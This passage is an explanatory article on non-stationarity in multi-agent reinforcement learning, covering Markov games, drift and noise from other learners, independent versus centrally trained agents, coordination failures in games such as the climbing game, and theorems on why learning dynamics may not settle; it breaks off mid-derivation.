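# Non-stationarity in multi-agent reinforcement learning and the effects of adding learning agents

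## What changes when several agents learn at once?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Examples include warehouse robots that divide up incoming orders, programs that play card or video games against each other, and simulated cars that learn to merge onto a busy road. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward, but that reward also depends on what the other agents do. Whenever one agent learns, the problem facing the others changes. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

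Adding agents can make the difficulty worse because, as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) note in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, the other agents must adapt to each additional learner as it changes. But each additional learner also produces experience that other agents may be able to learn from. Adding agents can therefore slow training down or speed it up, depending on details that can already be seen in the basic theory.

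### Reinforcement learning with one agent

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, s, and picks an action, a. It then receives a numerical reward, r, and the environment moves to a new state, s′. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward rule R(s, a) gives the reward. The agent normally starts without knowing either rule. It picks actions using a policy, π(a | s), which today is usually a neural network. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

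The textbook's running example is a Mars rover that has to get back to its base. It can drive straight down a steep slope, where it has an even chance of arriving (+10) or crashing (−10). It can also take a slower route past two sites, with some risk of getting stuck. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the expected return is 0 for the slope and 4.1 for the slower route. These expected returns are action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with correct action values for the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest value in each state.

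Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely used algorithms, estimates these values from experience. After every step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one based on what has just happened, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close. So that it does not miss better options, the agent also takes a random action every so often, with a probability called the exploration rate. Policy gradient methods work on the policy itself. They adjust its parameters θ in the direction E[G ∇ log π(a | s)], where G is the return that followed the action, and so make actions more likely when high returns came after them.

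In a finite environment, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and T and R stay the same. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number; a rate of 1/k on the k-th try does this. T and R must stay the same because they appear as constants in the Bellman equation, whose unique solution is the optimal action values. Q-learning's updates pull its estimates towards that solution. If T or R changes, the solution moves, and an agent with a shrinking learning rate follows it ever more slowly. Policy gradient methods also need a stable environment, since an average over past experience gives the right direction only if the environment still behaves as it did when the agent gathered that experience.

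As Albrecht and colleagues point out, even a single agent has a somewhat unstable learning target. It bases its estimates partly on its earlier ones, and its policy changes as it learns. Its environment stays fixed, though, whereas with several learners the environment also appears to change.

### The Markov game

The usual model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has a set of states and N agents, each with its own actions and reward rule. At every step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the list of all their choices, so the transition rule is T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). With a single agent, the Markov game reduces to the model above.

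Markov games come in three types, depending on how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, as when every robot in a warehouse team gets a point for each order the team completes. In a two-player competitive game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. All other games are mixed, as in driving, where everyone wants to avoid a collision but each driver also wants to get home quickly.

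An agent often observes only part of the state. A lone agent can make up for much of what it misses by remembering earlier observations. When there are other agents, an agent also has to predict what they will do, and this problem is central to the analysis in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025). The derivation below instead assumes that every agent observes the full state.

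### The environment as one agent meets it

Take two agents, and suppose that agent 1 records only the state, its own action, its reward and the next state. How likely is it to land in s′ after playing a₁ in s? That depends on what agent 2 does, which agent 1 does not record. Agent 2 plays a₂ with probability π₂(a₂ | s), and the game then moves to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). Multiplying the two and adding up over agent 2's possible actions gives

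T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂).

Agent 1's effective transition rule is thus the true rule averaged over agent 2's policy. The same step gives its effective reward rule:

R₁(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · r₁(s, a₁, a₂),

where r₁ is the reward rule of the game. With more agents, the product of all the others' probabilities takes the place of π₂. The game's own rules T and r₁ never change. But π₂ stands inside both sums, so each time agent 2 updates its policy, agent 1 faces a different T₁ and a different R₁.

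For example, two agents might play a game in which each chooses A or B, and each gets a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The game has one state and lasts one step, so an action's value is its expected reward. If one agent plays A with probability p, then A is worth p to the other agent and B is worth 1 − p.

| Partner's chance of playing A | Value of A | Value of B | Best reply |
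|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |

Suppose the partner's chance of playing A drops from 0.8 to 0.3 during training. The average reward of an agent that always plays A then falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and the best reply changes from A to B, although the payoffs are the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states the problem formally using this effect, in which an agent's expected return can change between one update and the next even though the game and the agent's own policy stay the same.

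An agent's best policy is therefore undefined unless the other agents' policies are specified. The standard replacement is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The matching game has three equilibria: both agents play A, both play B, or each tosses a fair coin. In the third, each agent earns only 0.5 on average, but neither can do better unless the other also changes its policy.

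If agent 1 could also record the partner's action, it could keep a table of joint actions, with 1 for (A, A) and (B, B) and 0 for the mismatches, and it would never have to revise an entry. In general, the transition rule T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is stationary once all the actions are on record. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), therefore describes agents that train with this information as perceiving a stationary environment. This is true of the one-step rule but only partly true of values. In a game of many steps, the value of a joint action includes future rewards, which depend on how the others will play later, so it shifts when their policies do. Even with a perfect table, agent 1 still needs an estimate of p to decide what to play, because it has to choose before it observes the partner's action.

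The system as a whole follows a fixed rule if its state includes the state of the game, every learner's parameters, and any stored experience and counters the algorithms use. At each step, the agents draw actions from their policies, the game responds, and the learning algorithms update the parameters. Lin and colleagues write this update as a map from the current parameters to the next ones. The non-stationarity comes from what a single agent leaves out of its description of the world.

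This clarifies the problem more than it solves it. The missing part of the state may consist of millions of network weights, which are of little use to another agent even when it can access them. A system with fixed laws may also never settle. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, an agent that leans towards paper teaches its opponent to favour scissors, which teaches the agent to favour rock, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

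The wider view does explain a result in *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011). A process is Markovian if the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, whatever happened earlier, and the proofs for Q-learning rely on this property. The paper gives formal conditions under which the property fails for an agent that learns alongside others without communicating with them. These conditions depend on what the paper calls divergent learning paths, and on whether an agent can observe the effects of the others' actions. Suppose early luck has brought the partner to p = 0.8 in one training run of the matching game and to p = 0.3 in another. Agent 1 is in the same state in both runs and plays the same action, but its chance of a reward differs, only because the runs have different histories.

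### Drift and noise

The matching game has another difficulty that is easy to confuse with non-stationarity. If the partner stops learning and keeps playing A with probability 0.8, agent 1's rewards for playing A still vary, for example 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The game itself has no randomness, so all of this variation, called cross-agent noise, comes from the partner's random choices. Drift is a change in the partner's policy between updates, such as the move of p from 0.8 to 0.3.

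Drift and noise can each occur without the other. A partner that plays A every time for a month and then switches to B every time produces drift without noise, while one that plays A with a fixed probability of 0.8 produces only noise. Agent 1 cannot tell them apart from a single disappointing result, since a 0 may be bad luck or the first sign of a changed partner. In ordinary training both are present, partly because the partner explores. If it rates A best and its exploration rate is 0.4, it picks at random 40 per cent of the time and lands on B in half of those cases, so p is 0.8. This produces noise while the exploration rate stays constant, but most training schemes lower the rate, which changes p and causes drift.

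The distinction matters because noise and drift call for opposite treatment. Averaging reduces noise. A single reward for playing A has a standard deviation of 0.4, while the mean of 100 such rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.04. But a long average adapts slowly to drift. Suppose agent 1 has averaged over 1,000 plays of A at p = 0.8 when the partner changes and p drops to 0.3. If agent 1 keeps averaging over its whole history, as it does with the textbook learning rate of 1/k, it needs about 1,500 more plays to bring its estimate down to 0.5. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it needs about nine. However, a constant rate keeps the estimate fluctuating even when the partner has stopped learning, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 around a true value of 0.8.

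*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) lists non-stationarity and stochasticity as separate obstacles to coordination, and counts the other agents' exploration as a third. However, the simplest approaches in effect treat changes in the other agents as random fluctuations, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017).

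Recording the other agents' actions also helps with noise. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays rock twice, beating scissors (+1) and then losing to paper (−1). If the agent estimates values only for its own actions, rock averages 0. If it estimates values for joint actions, it has exactly +1 for rock against scissors and −1 for rock against paper, so the rewards no longer look random.

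### Three ways of organising the training

In independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) calls this "intentional obliviousness". The approach is simple because each agent's learning problem does not grow with the number of possible joint actions. However, it does nothing to reduce the drift and noise that the other agents introduce, and it does well on some tasks but never converges on others.

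Training often takes place in a simulator, where information about all agents is available. Centralised training with decentralised execution takes advantage of this. A common design gives each agent a critic, a network that estimates values from all agents' observations and actions. The design uses the critic's estimates to train the agent's policy, which receives only that agent's own observations. After training, the designers discard the critic, and each agent acts using only its policy.

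With parameter sharing, all agents use one network and train it on their combined experience, so every update changes all of them. This suits agents with interchangeable roles, which can still behave differently because their observations differ. In the matching game, two copies that both play A with probability p each have an expected reward of p² + (1 − p)², or 0.68 at p = 0.8. This is a fixed function of one network's parameters, so a learning algorithm that accounts for both copies need not treat the partner as a changing part of the environment.

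### Early work and two maps of the field

Researchers have compared independent and cooperating agents since the field began. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared independent learners with agents that shared what they sensed, their episodes of experience or their learned policies. Sharing policies or episodes sped up learning but required communication. On joint tasks, cooperating agents eventually did much better than independent ones, though they could learn slowly at first. In 1994, Michael Littman introduced Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley had described in 1953, to reinforcement learning and presented an algorithm for the competitive case. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished learners that value only their own actions from learners that value joint actions and estimate the other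 agents' strategies.

Much of the later work tries to cope with drift, and two surveys classify it. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms into five categories of increasing sophistication, which the matching game can illustrate. They use "opponent" for any other agent, friendly or not. An agent that *ignores* the problem treats p as a constant. One that *forgets* gives more weight to recent plays, as the constant learning rate did above. One that *responds to target opponents* prepares for a particular type of partner, such as one that plays its part in an equilibrium. One that *learns models* estimates p from the partner's observed choices and plays the best reply. An agent in the most sophisticated category, *theory of mind*, allows for the possibility that the partner is also modelling it. The survey also separates opponents that change smoothly from those that change abruptly.

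Papoudakis and colleagues, who cover only methods based on deep neural networks, group them by technique: critics with access to all agents' information, decentralised methods such as self-play (in which a network trains against current or earlier versions of itself), opponent modelling, meta-learning (which prepares a network to adapt after a few updates), and communication between agents. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues instead rank algorithms by how much an agent assumes about the others. Both schemes include opponent modelling, but Papoudakis and colleagues also treat a critic that observes every agent's actions as a separate remedy, even though the agent it trains may have no model of the others.

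## What goes wrong when each learner ignores that the others are learning?

Independent learning, in which each agent ignores that the others are learning, is the simplest approach in Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' ranking. When it fails, the cause is sometimes drift, sometimes noise, and often both.

### Chasing an opponent that moves

Matching pennies is a competitive two-player game in which each player shows heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The other, the mismatcher, wins 1 if they differ and loses 1 if they match. In the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time, because an opponent can exploit a player who favours one side.

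Suppose that both players learn by policy gradient. If the matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q, the matcher's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the mismatcher's is the same number with the opposite sign. Each learner takes small steps in the direction that raises its own expected reward. With a step size of 0.05, the two simultaneous updates are

p ← p + 0.1 (2q − 1)

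q ← q − 0.1 (2p − 1).

The table follows the learners from a start at which the matcher favours heads.

| Updates so far | Matcher's chance of heads | Mismatcher's chance of heads | Main change over the next eight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | The mismatcher moves to tails, because the matcher favours heads |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.15 | The matcher follows to tails |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.51 | The mismatcher moves to heads, because the matcher favours tails |
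| 24 | 0.51 | 0.98 | The matcher follows to heads |

After 32 updates the matcher plays heads every time, and the cycle begins again from a more extreme position. Each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.04 (1 + 16η² for a step size of η), so smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never stop it. Because the gradients are exact, the cycling comes entirely from drift rather than noise, and more data per update would not help. With many players, the path can become chaotic.

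Varying the step size can damp the cycle. Under Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso's win-or-learn-fast rule (2002), an agent takes small steps when it is winning and large ones when it is losing. As Matignon and colleagues explain, the agent decides whether it is winning by comparing the expected value of its current policy with that of its average policy. In matching pennies, the average policy is close to half heads and half tails. Away from the equilibrium, one player is usually winning while the other is losing. If losing steps are twice the size of winning ones and both are very small, each quarter of the cycle ends about 30 per cent closer to the equilibrium than it began.

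### Settling for a safe but poor choice

Agents that share a reward have no reason to keep countering each other, but they can still settle on a poor joint action. Claus and Boutilier showed this in 1998 with the climbing game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the number in the matching cell of the payoff table.

| | Column player: a | Column player: b | Column player: c |
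|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row player: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row player: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both play a, but early in training both agents act almost at random. Against a partner that picks each action a third of the time, the row player earns an average of −6.33 from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c. The column player earns −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore move away from a and start playing c, for a reward of 5. If they keep exploring, the row player then discovers that b earns 6 against c. Once the row player switches to b, the column player discovers that b earns 7 against b, and both agents keep playing b.

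From that point, neither agent can improve alone. If each acts at random one step in ten, an agent that tries action *a* finds its partner also playing *a* only once in 30 tries, and its average reward for *a* is −27.6. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. In their survey *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning*, Gronauer and Diepold (2021) explain that agents come to prefer a suboptimal equilibrium because its actions do relatively well against arbitrary choices by the others.

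An independent learner first goes wrong because it averages the 11 and the −30 into one number, not because of drift. The averages are accurate for a partner that plays at random, and would be the same if that partner never learned. Recording the partner's actions did not help much either. The joint-action learners that Claus and Boutilier also tested could learn that (a, a) gives a reward of 11, but they still weighted each reward by how often the partner had played the matching action, so action a looked just as bad. Claus and Boutilier prove that, in repeated games with shared rewards, both types of learner will almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep exploring at a suitably declining rate, but that equilibrium is not necessarily the best one.

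An independent learner can do better if it gives less weight to bad results. The extreme version is distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2000. It keeps the highest value it has found for each action and ignores anything lower. Hysteretic learning is a milder version that Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007. It has two learning rates: α for raising an estimate and a smaller β for lowering it. Suppose β is a tenth of α and the partner plays at random. The estimate Q for action a then settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

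11 − Q = 0.1 × [(Q + 30) + (Q − 0)],

which gives Q = 6.67. The same calculation for the other two actions reverses the row player's ranking.

| Row player's action | Possible rewards | Ordinary average | Hysteretic estimate (β = α/10) | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11, −30, 0 | −6.33 | 6.67 | 11 |
| b | −30, 7, 6 | −5.67 | 4.76 | 7 |
| c | 0, 0, 5 | 1.67 | 4.17 | 5 |

Lenient learning, which Liviu Panait and colleagues proposed in 2006, changes how optimistic the agent is over time. Early in training, a low reward probably means that the partner was exploring, so the agent ignores most low rewards. Later, a low reward is better evidence about the action itself, so the agent ignores fewer of them. The agent keeps a temperature for each action, which falls every time it picks that action, and it becomes less lenient as the temperature falls. A version for deep networks by Gregory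 Palmer and colleagues (2018) stores these temperatures alongside past experiences. According to Gronauer and Diepold, it can overcome relative overgeneralisation.

Optimistic learners do worse when payoffs are random. Matignon and colleagues ran the climbing game 500 times per setting, after tuning each algorithm by trial and error. With fixed payoffs, ordinary Q-learning found the joint action worth 11 in 16 per cent of runs, while distributed and hysteretic Q-learning always found it. When the payoff for (b, b) was either 14 or 0 with equal probability, which leaves its average at 7, hysteretic learners succeeded in 82 per cent of runs. Distributed Q-learning succeeded in only 7 per cent, because it keeps 14 as its estimate for b and so rates b above a. When every payoff was random, hysteretic learning never succeeded. The best method in the comparison, which tracks how often each action's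 highest reward recurs, succeeded in 58 per cent of runs.

### Noise from the others' exploration

Exploration can also break up good coordination. Suppose both agents in the climbing game have learned to prefer a, but each still acts at random a fraction ε of the time. The average payoff of a is then 11 − 17.3ε for either agent, while that of c is 1.7ε for the row player and 3.7ε for the column player. At ε = 0.6, a yields only 0.6 for each agent, while c yields 1.0 for the row player and 2.2 for the column player. Each agent therefore abandons the better action because of its partner's random exploration, even if the partner's preference has not changed.

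Exploration by other agents can hide the reward for a good joint action. With two agents, this takes a very high exploration rate, but with more agents a much lower one can be enough. If each of N agents departs from its preferred action one time in ten, the chance that all the others act as intended is 0.9 to the power N − 1. That is 0.9 for 2 agents, 0.39 for 10 and under 0.006 for 50. In a task where a single slip spoils the result, an agent in a group of 50 would receive the true reward for a good joint action only about once in every 175 times it plays its part. Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem. They add that agents can make it worse by adapting too quickly to a partner's exploratory action, because the partner then has to adapt in turn.

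Each agent could explore less, but to bring the figure for 50 agents back up to 0.9, each would have to explore only about once in 465 steps, 47 times less often than before. Most training schemes instead start with a lot of exploration and reduce it, and the result can depend heavily on the schedule. Matignon and colleagues tested this in a two-agent game with two equilibria worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty of −100 if the agents aimed for different equilibria worth 10. Ordinary Q-learning found one of the best equilibria in anywhere from 0 to 97 per cent of runs, depending only on how fast exploration was reduced.

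In a version for more agents, the same researchers gave groups that failed to coordinate a penalty of −100. When the other rewards were fixed, ordinary Q-learning always succeeded with two to five agents. When the reward for the safe choice was random, its success rate was 100 per cent with two agents, 98 per cent with three, 6 per cent with four and 10 per cent with five, even though the larger groups trained for up to eight times as long. Some of this drop may be because a good exploration schedule is hard to find for larger groups.

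How much other learners interfere depends on how many of them affect the reward at a given moment, which may be far fewer than the total. The largest test in the study has 270 simulated actuators that push an object across a surface, but only the 16 or so under and beside the object affect each move. Each actuator explored once in 2,000 steps, so the chance that any of those 16 explored at a given moment was below 1 per cent. After 300 trials, ordinary Q-learning moved the object to its goal in about 20 steps. The agents had clearly learned something, although the ideal is about three steps and their policies were still unstable.

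### Memories of partners that no longer exist

Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate action values, adds another difficulty. The agent stores its experiences in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, which lets it reuse each experience and keeps the network from fitting only the latest events. With several learners, however, the memory also contains experiences with partners' old policies.

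In the earlier matching game, two agents earn 1 for choosing the same letter. Suppose one agent has stored 1,000 plays of A from when its partner played A with probability 0.8, and 200 from after that probability fell to 0.3. The stored rewards for A average about 0.72, so A still looks good, although B is now the better choice.

Early deep multi-agent systems avoided the problem by turning replay off or keeping only recent experiences, which wasted data. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two ways to keep the full memory. One is importance sampling, which reweights each stored experience by how likely the other agents would be to act the same way now. The weight is

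(probability of the others' actions under their current policies) ÷ (probability when the agent stored the experience).

In the example, an old play in which the partner chose A gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, and a play in which it chose B gets 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average of the old rewards is then 0.8 × 0.375 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0 = 0.3, the correct average for the new partner.

The correction is exact only if the agents observe the full state. The weights can also vary widely. Late in training, when agents explore little, most stored experiences get weights close to zero and a few get very large ones. Foerster and colleagues therefore limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which makes them less variable but introduces some bias.

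The other method, called a fingerprint, keeps old experiences at full weight but gives the network two extra inputs, the training iteration and the exploration rate when each experience was collected. The network can then learn that the same observation was worth less early in training, when the partners played badly, than later on.

The researchers tested both methods in StarCraft, a strategy video game, where teams of three or five agents, each controlling one marine, fought equal numbers of computer-controlled marines. Agents without replay did worst in every case, so replaying outdated experiences was better than replaying none. Importance sampling slightly helped networks that keep no memory of the episode, and the fingerprint helped them a lot. Combining the two gave no further benefit. Recurrent networks, which do keep such a memory, gained much less, and with three marines they gained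 nothing. They could already estimate an experience's age from the episode itself, for example when allies moved at random, as they do early in training.

Other researchers combined replay with the optimistic rules from the climbing game. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one such system, in which hysteretic agents also sample the same time periods from their replay memories. Policy gradient methods mostly avoid the problem because they usually learn from new experience and then discard it.

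### Measurements in two applied systems

Few studies isolate the effect of a second learner. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues, 2022) does so in a simulated computer network whose routers learn where to send requests for data. Each learning router chose between two neighbours and received a higher reward when data came back quickly and without retransmissions. In one run, a single router learned while all the others used the best known route. In another, a second router further along the path learned at the same time, and the first router's reward was lower and fluctuated more. The paper shows this only as curves, without numbers for the size of the loss.

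This is direct evidence that adding a learner can hurt, but it does not separate drift from noise. The second router both changed its policy and explored, and the experiment had no control in which that router kept a fixed random policy. With four learning routers, throughput was 10 to 36 per cent below that of a simple rule that always takes the shortest route. Delayed rewards probably account for some of this gap, since most measured delays exceeded 300 milliseconds on a path that should take about 50. The learning rate may also contribute, since the paper reports a value of 1.0 and deep networks usually need rates well below 0.01. The routers also faced the replay dilemma, because replay made their rewards swing less but the rewards then did not rise as training went on.

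In *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020) simulated a four-by-four grid of junctions, each with its own independent Q-learner. The non-stationarity they measured came from changing traffic and poor sensors. Every 20,000 steps, the traffic switched between an even flow in both directions and a much heavier flow in one. Signals that measured both the queues and the density of approaching traffic soon adapted, and later switches did not set them back. Signals that measured only the queues had to relearn after each switch. With coarser queue measurements, waiting times rose up to threefold after a switch.

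The 16 signals were all learning at the same time, yet they cut total waiting time to about 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 for fixed timings. Alegre and colleagues judged the other signals' learning to be "a minor obstacle". They did not test this by letting one signal learn while the others stayed fixed, and they expected a larger effect in more complex networks. Still, the result is plausible because each signal's reward was the reduction in waiting time at its own junction, which its neighbours affected only through the cars they sent on. In the climbing game, by contrast, the partner's choice can change an agent's reward from 11 to −30.

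### Why independent learning often works anyway

By 2020, many researchers expected independent learners to perform worse than methods with centralised training. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) challenged this with an independent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method. PPO limits how far one round of updates can move a policy. If an action had a probability of 0.5 before the round, then under the usual setting, raising it above 0.6 does not improve PPO's objective any further. When every agent learns this way, each one's partners also change more gradually.

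The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared independent PPO with published results for multi-agent PPO, which adds a critic with information about the full state. After 10 million steps, independent PPO won 80 per cent of test battles on one hard map, where multi-agent PPO won none. On two others it won 60 per cent against multi-agent PPO's 9, and 90 per cent against 80. When the researchers removed PPO's limits on updates, it performed poorly on all six maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate did not make up for this, so small steps alone do not explain the benefit. The researchers suggest that the limits suppress occasional updates that would wreck a policy.

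However, these agents were not fully independent, because they shared parameters. Independent PPO also failed on a hunting task that, like the climbing game, punishes an agent for acting without its partner. The researchers suggest that the StarCraft battles avoid this problem because agents can coordinate through a sequence of easier steps, without all having to make the right choice at once.

A broader comparison found more mixed results. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine algorithms on 25 tasks. On the StarCraft map where independent PPO had won 80 per cent of games and multi-agent PPO none, the two scored about the same, 18.0 and 17.1. The earlier gap may therefore be due in large part to tuning or the length of training. On another map, multi-agent PPO scored 17.8 and independent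 PPO 11.4.

The centralised critic helped most when agents could observe little of their surroundings. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, multi-agent PPO scored 49.4 and independent PPO 31.8. With only two robots, which rarely block each other in the narrow aisles, the scores were 21.2 and 20.2. Independent Q-learning scored below 1 in all the warehouse tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute independent Q-learning's weakness in tasks that need close coordination largely to outdated replay data, but that cannot be the whole explanation in the warehouse. Two centralised methods that also learn action values did just as badly there, probably because rewards are rare.

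The benchmark also included the climbing game, played for 25 rounds. Perfect play would earn 275, but most algorithms scored 175, or 7 per round. In a related game with a safe option worth 2 and a best option worth 10, all nine algorithms settled on the safe option whenever the penalty for a mismatch was 25 or more. Six of the nine used centralised critics or shared value estimates in training, so these methods alone do not solve the problem.

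Independent PPO remains a standard baseline. *Coordination Matters* (2026) uses it in a new benchmark, and *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it in work on engineering systems. In a board game that mixes cooperation and competition, *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) found that multi-agent PPO learned faster than independent learners and kept earning higher returns. The multi-agent PPO critic had access to the full game state during training, so the method's lead may come as much from this extra information as from coping better with the other agents' learning.

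## Does learning become less likely to settle as players are added?

In matching pennies, two independent learners circle the equilibrium without reaching it. A better learning rule might reach it in that game, but two theorems show that no rule in certain broad classes reaches equilibrium in every game. Both theorems apply even with two players, so they don't show that larger groups do worse. Whether adding players makes learning less likely to settle depends mostly on how strongly the players affect one another.

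### What no learning rule can guarantee

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied uncoupled learning rules, in which a player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is currently playing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent learners meet this condition, since they usually do not even observe what the others play. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has only one equilibrium.

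One version of the proof uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A successful mismatch pays 1, and in the only equilibrium everyone plays each action half the time. If one of player 3's two ways of mismatching pays 1.04 instead, player 3 is indifferent between its actions only if player 1 plays one of its actions with probability about 0.51 rather than 0.50. Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1's learning rule cannot use. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) describes this as a hidden parameter controlling the equilibrium.

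A rule that converges in the altered game must leave player 1 at 0.51 once the others are at 0.50. If player 1 strays to 0.51 in the basic game, its own payoffs and everyone's current play are the same as in the altered game, so the rule leaves it there too instead of returning it to 0.50. The same argument applies to the other two players. For small disturbances to die out, the three players' rates of self-correction would have to add up to a negative number, but here they add up to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell's other example has only two players, who choose from a continuous range of strategies.

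Uncoupled rules do converge in some families of games. Hart and Mas-Colell point to uncoupled rules that always reach equilibrium in two-player competitive games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the other's. The cycle in matching pennies therefore comes from the particular rule the players use. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by the same two researchers, shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows that players with extra internal memory can learn the equilibrium of the three-player game above. However, it also presents two games for which any rule that is stable at one game's equilibrium is unstable at the other's.

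Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction on information, so players may know everything about the game. The learning rule only has to be deterministic and continuous, and must not move players away from an equilibrium. Even so, they found a two-player game with three actions each in which no such rule converges. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. Convergence here means that some quantity falls steadily along every path until the players reach an equilibrium, and stays the same along the loop. If such a quantity existed, the players' paths would shrink the whole space of strategies into a thin tube around the loop. This is impossible because the tube has a hole through its middle and the space of strategies has none.

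Loops of equilibria are rare, and a tiny change to the payoffs usually breaks them up. For games without them, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges by computing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it, but there is no known efficient way to compute an equilibrium in general. They also extend the impossibility result to a wider family of games, for players that aim only for an approximate equilibrium, but this extension assumes that the rule stops at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover rules that move at random. A player that keeps jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this can take exponentially long.

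*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) calls this definition of convergence rather strong. Moving straight to a precomputed equilibrium succeeds from every starting point in every game, including the one with the loop. It fails the definition only because some paths start arbitrarily close to one equilibrium and travel to another on the same loop. The theorem therefore rules out this strong form of convergence, but players may still reach an equilibrium without it.

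### Random games with more players

Neither theorem shows how often learning fails in a typical game, or whether it fails more often with more players. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied this using games whose payoffs they drew at random and then kept fixed. Each of p players keeps a score Q for each of its actions and updates every score after each round:

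Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + expected payoff of a against the others' current strategies.

The player then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β Q(a)). The memory loss α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old payoffs fade. The intensity of choice β sets how strongly the player favours actions with high scores, and when β = 0 the player picks at random. If the other players keep their strategies fixed, an action's score approaches its payoff divided by α, so the player's choices depend on the payoffs multiplied by β/α. When α/β is high, players forget quickly or respond only weakly to scores, and their play is close to random.

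These players use expected payoffs, not the results of sampled actions, so there is no cross-agent noise. If their strategies never settle, drift is the only cause. Sanders and colleagues expect that adding noise would make irregular behaviour even more common.

A third parameter, Γ, describes how the players' payoffs relate. At Γ = −1, the payoffs of all players sum to zero. At Γ = 0 they are unrelated, and at Γ = p − 1, the highest possible value, everyone always receives the same payoff. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of actions, Sanders and colleagues calculated that learning settles on a single stable point only if

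α/β > √(e(p − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

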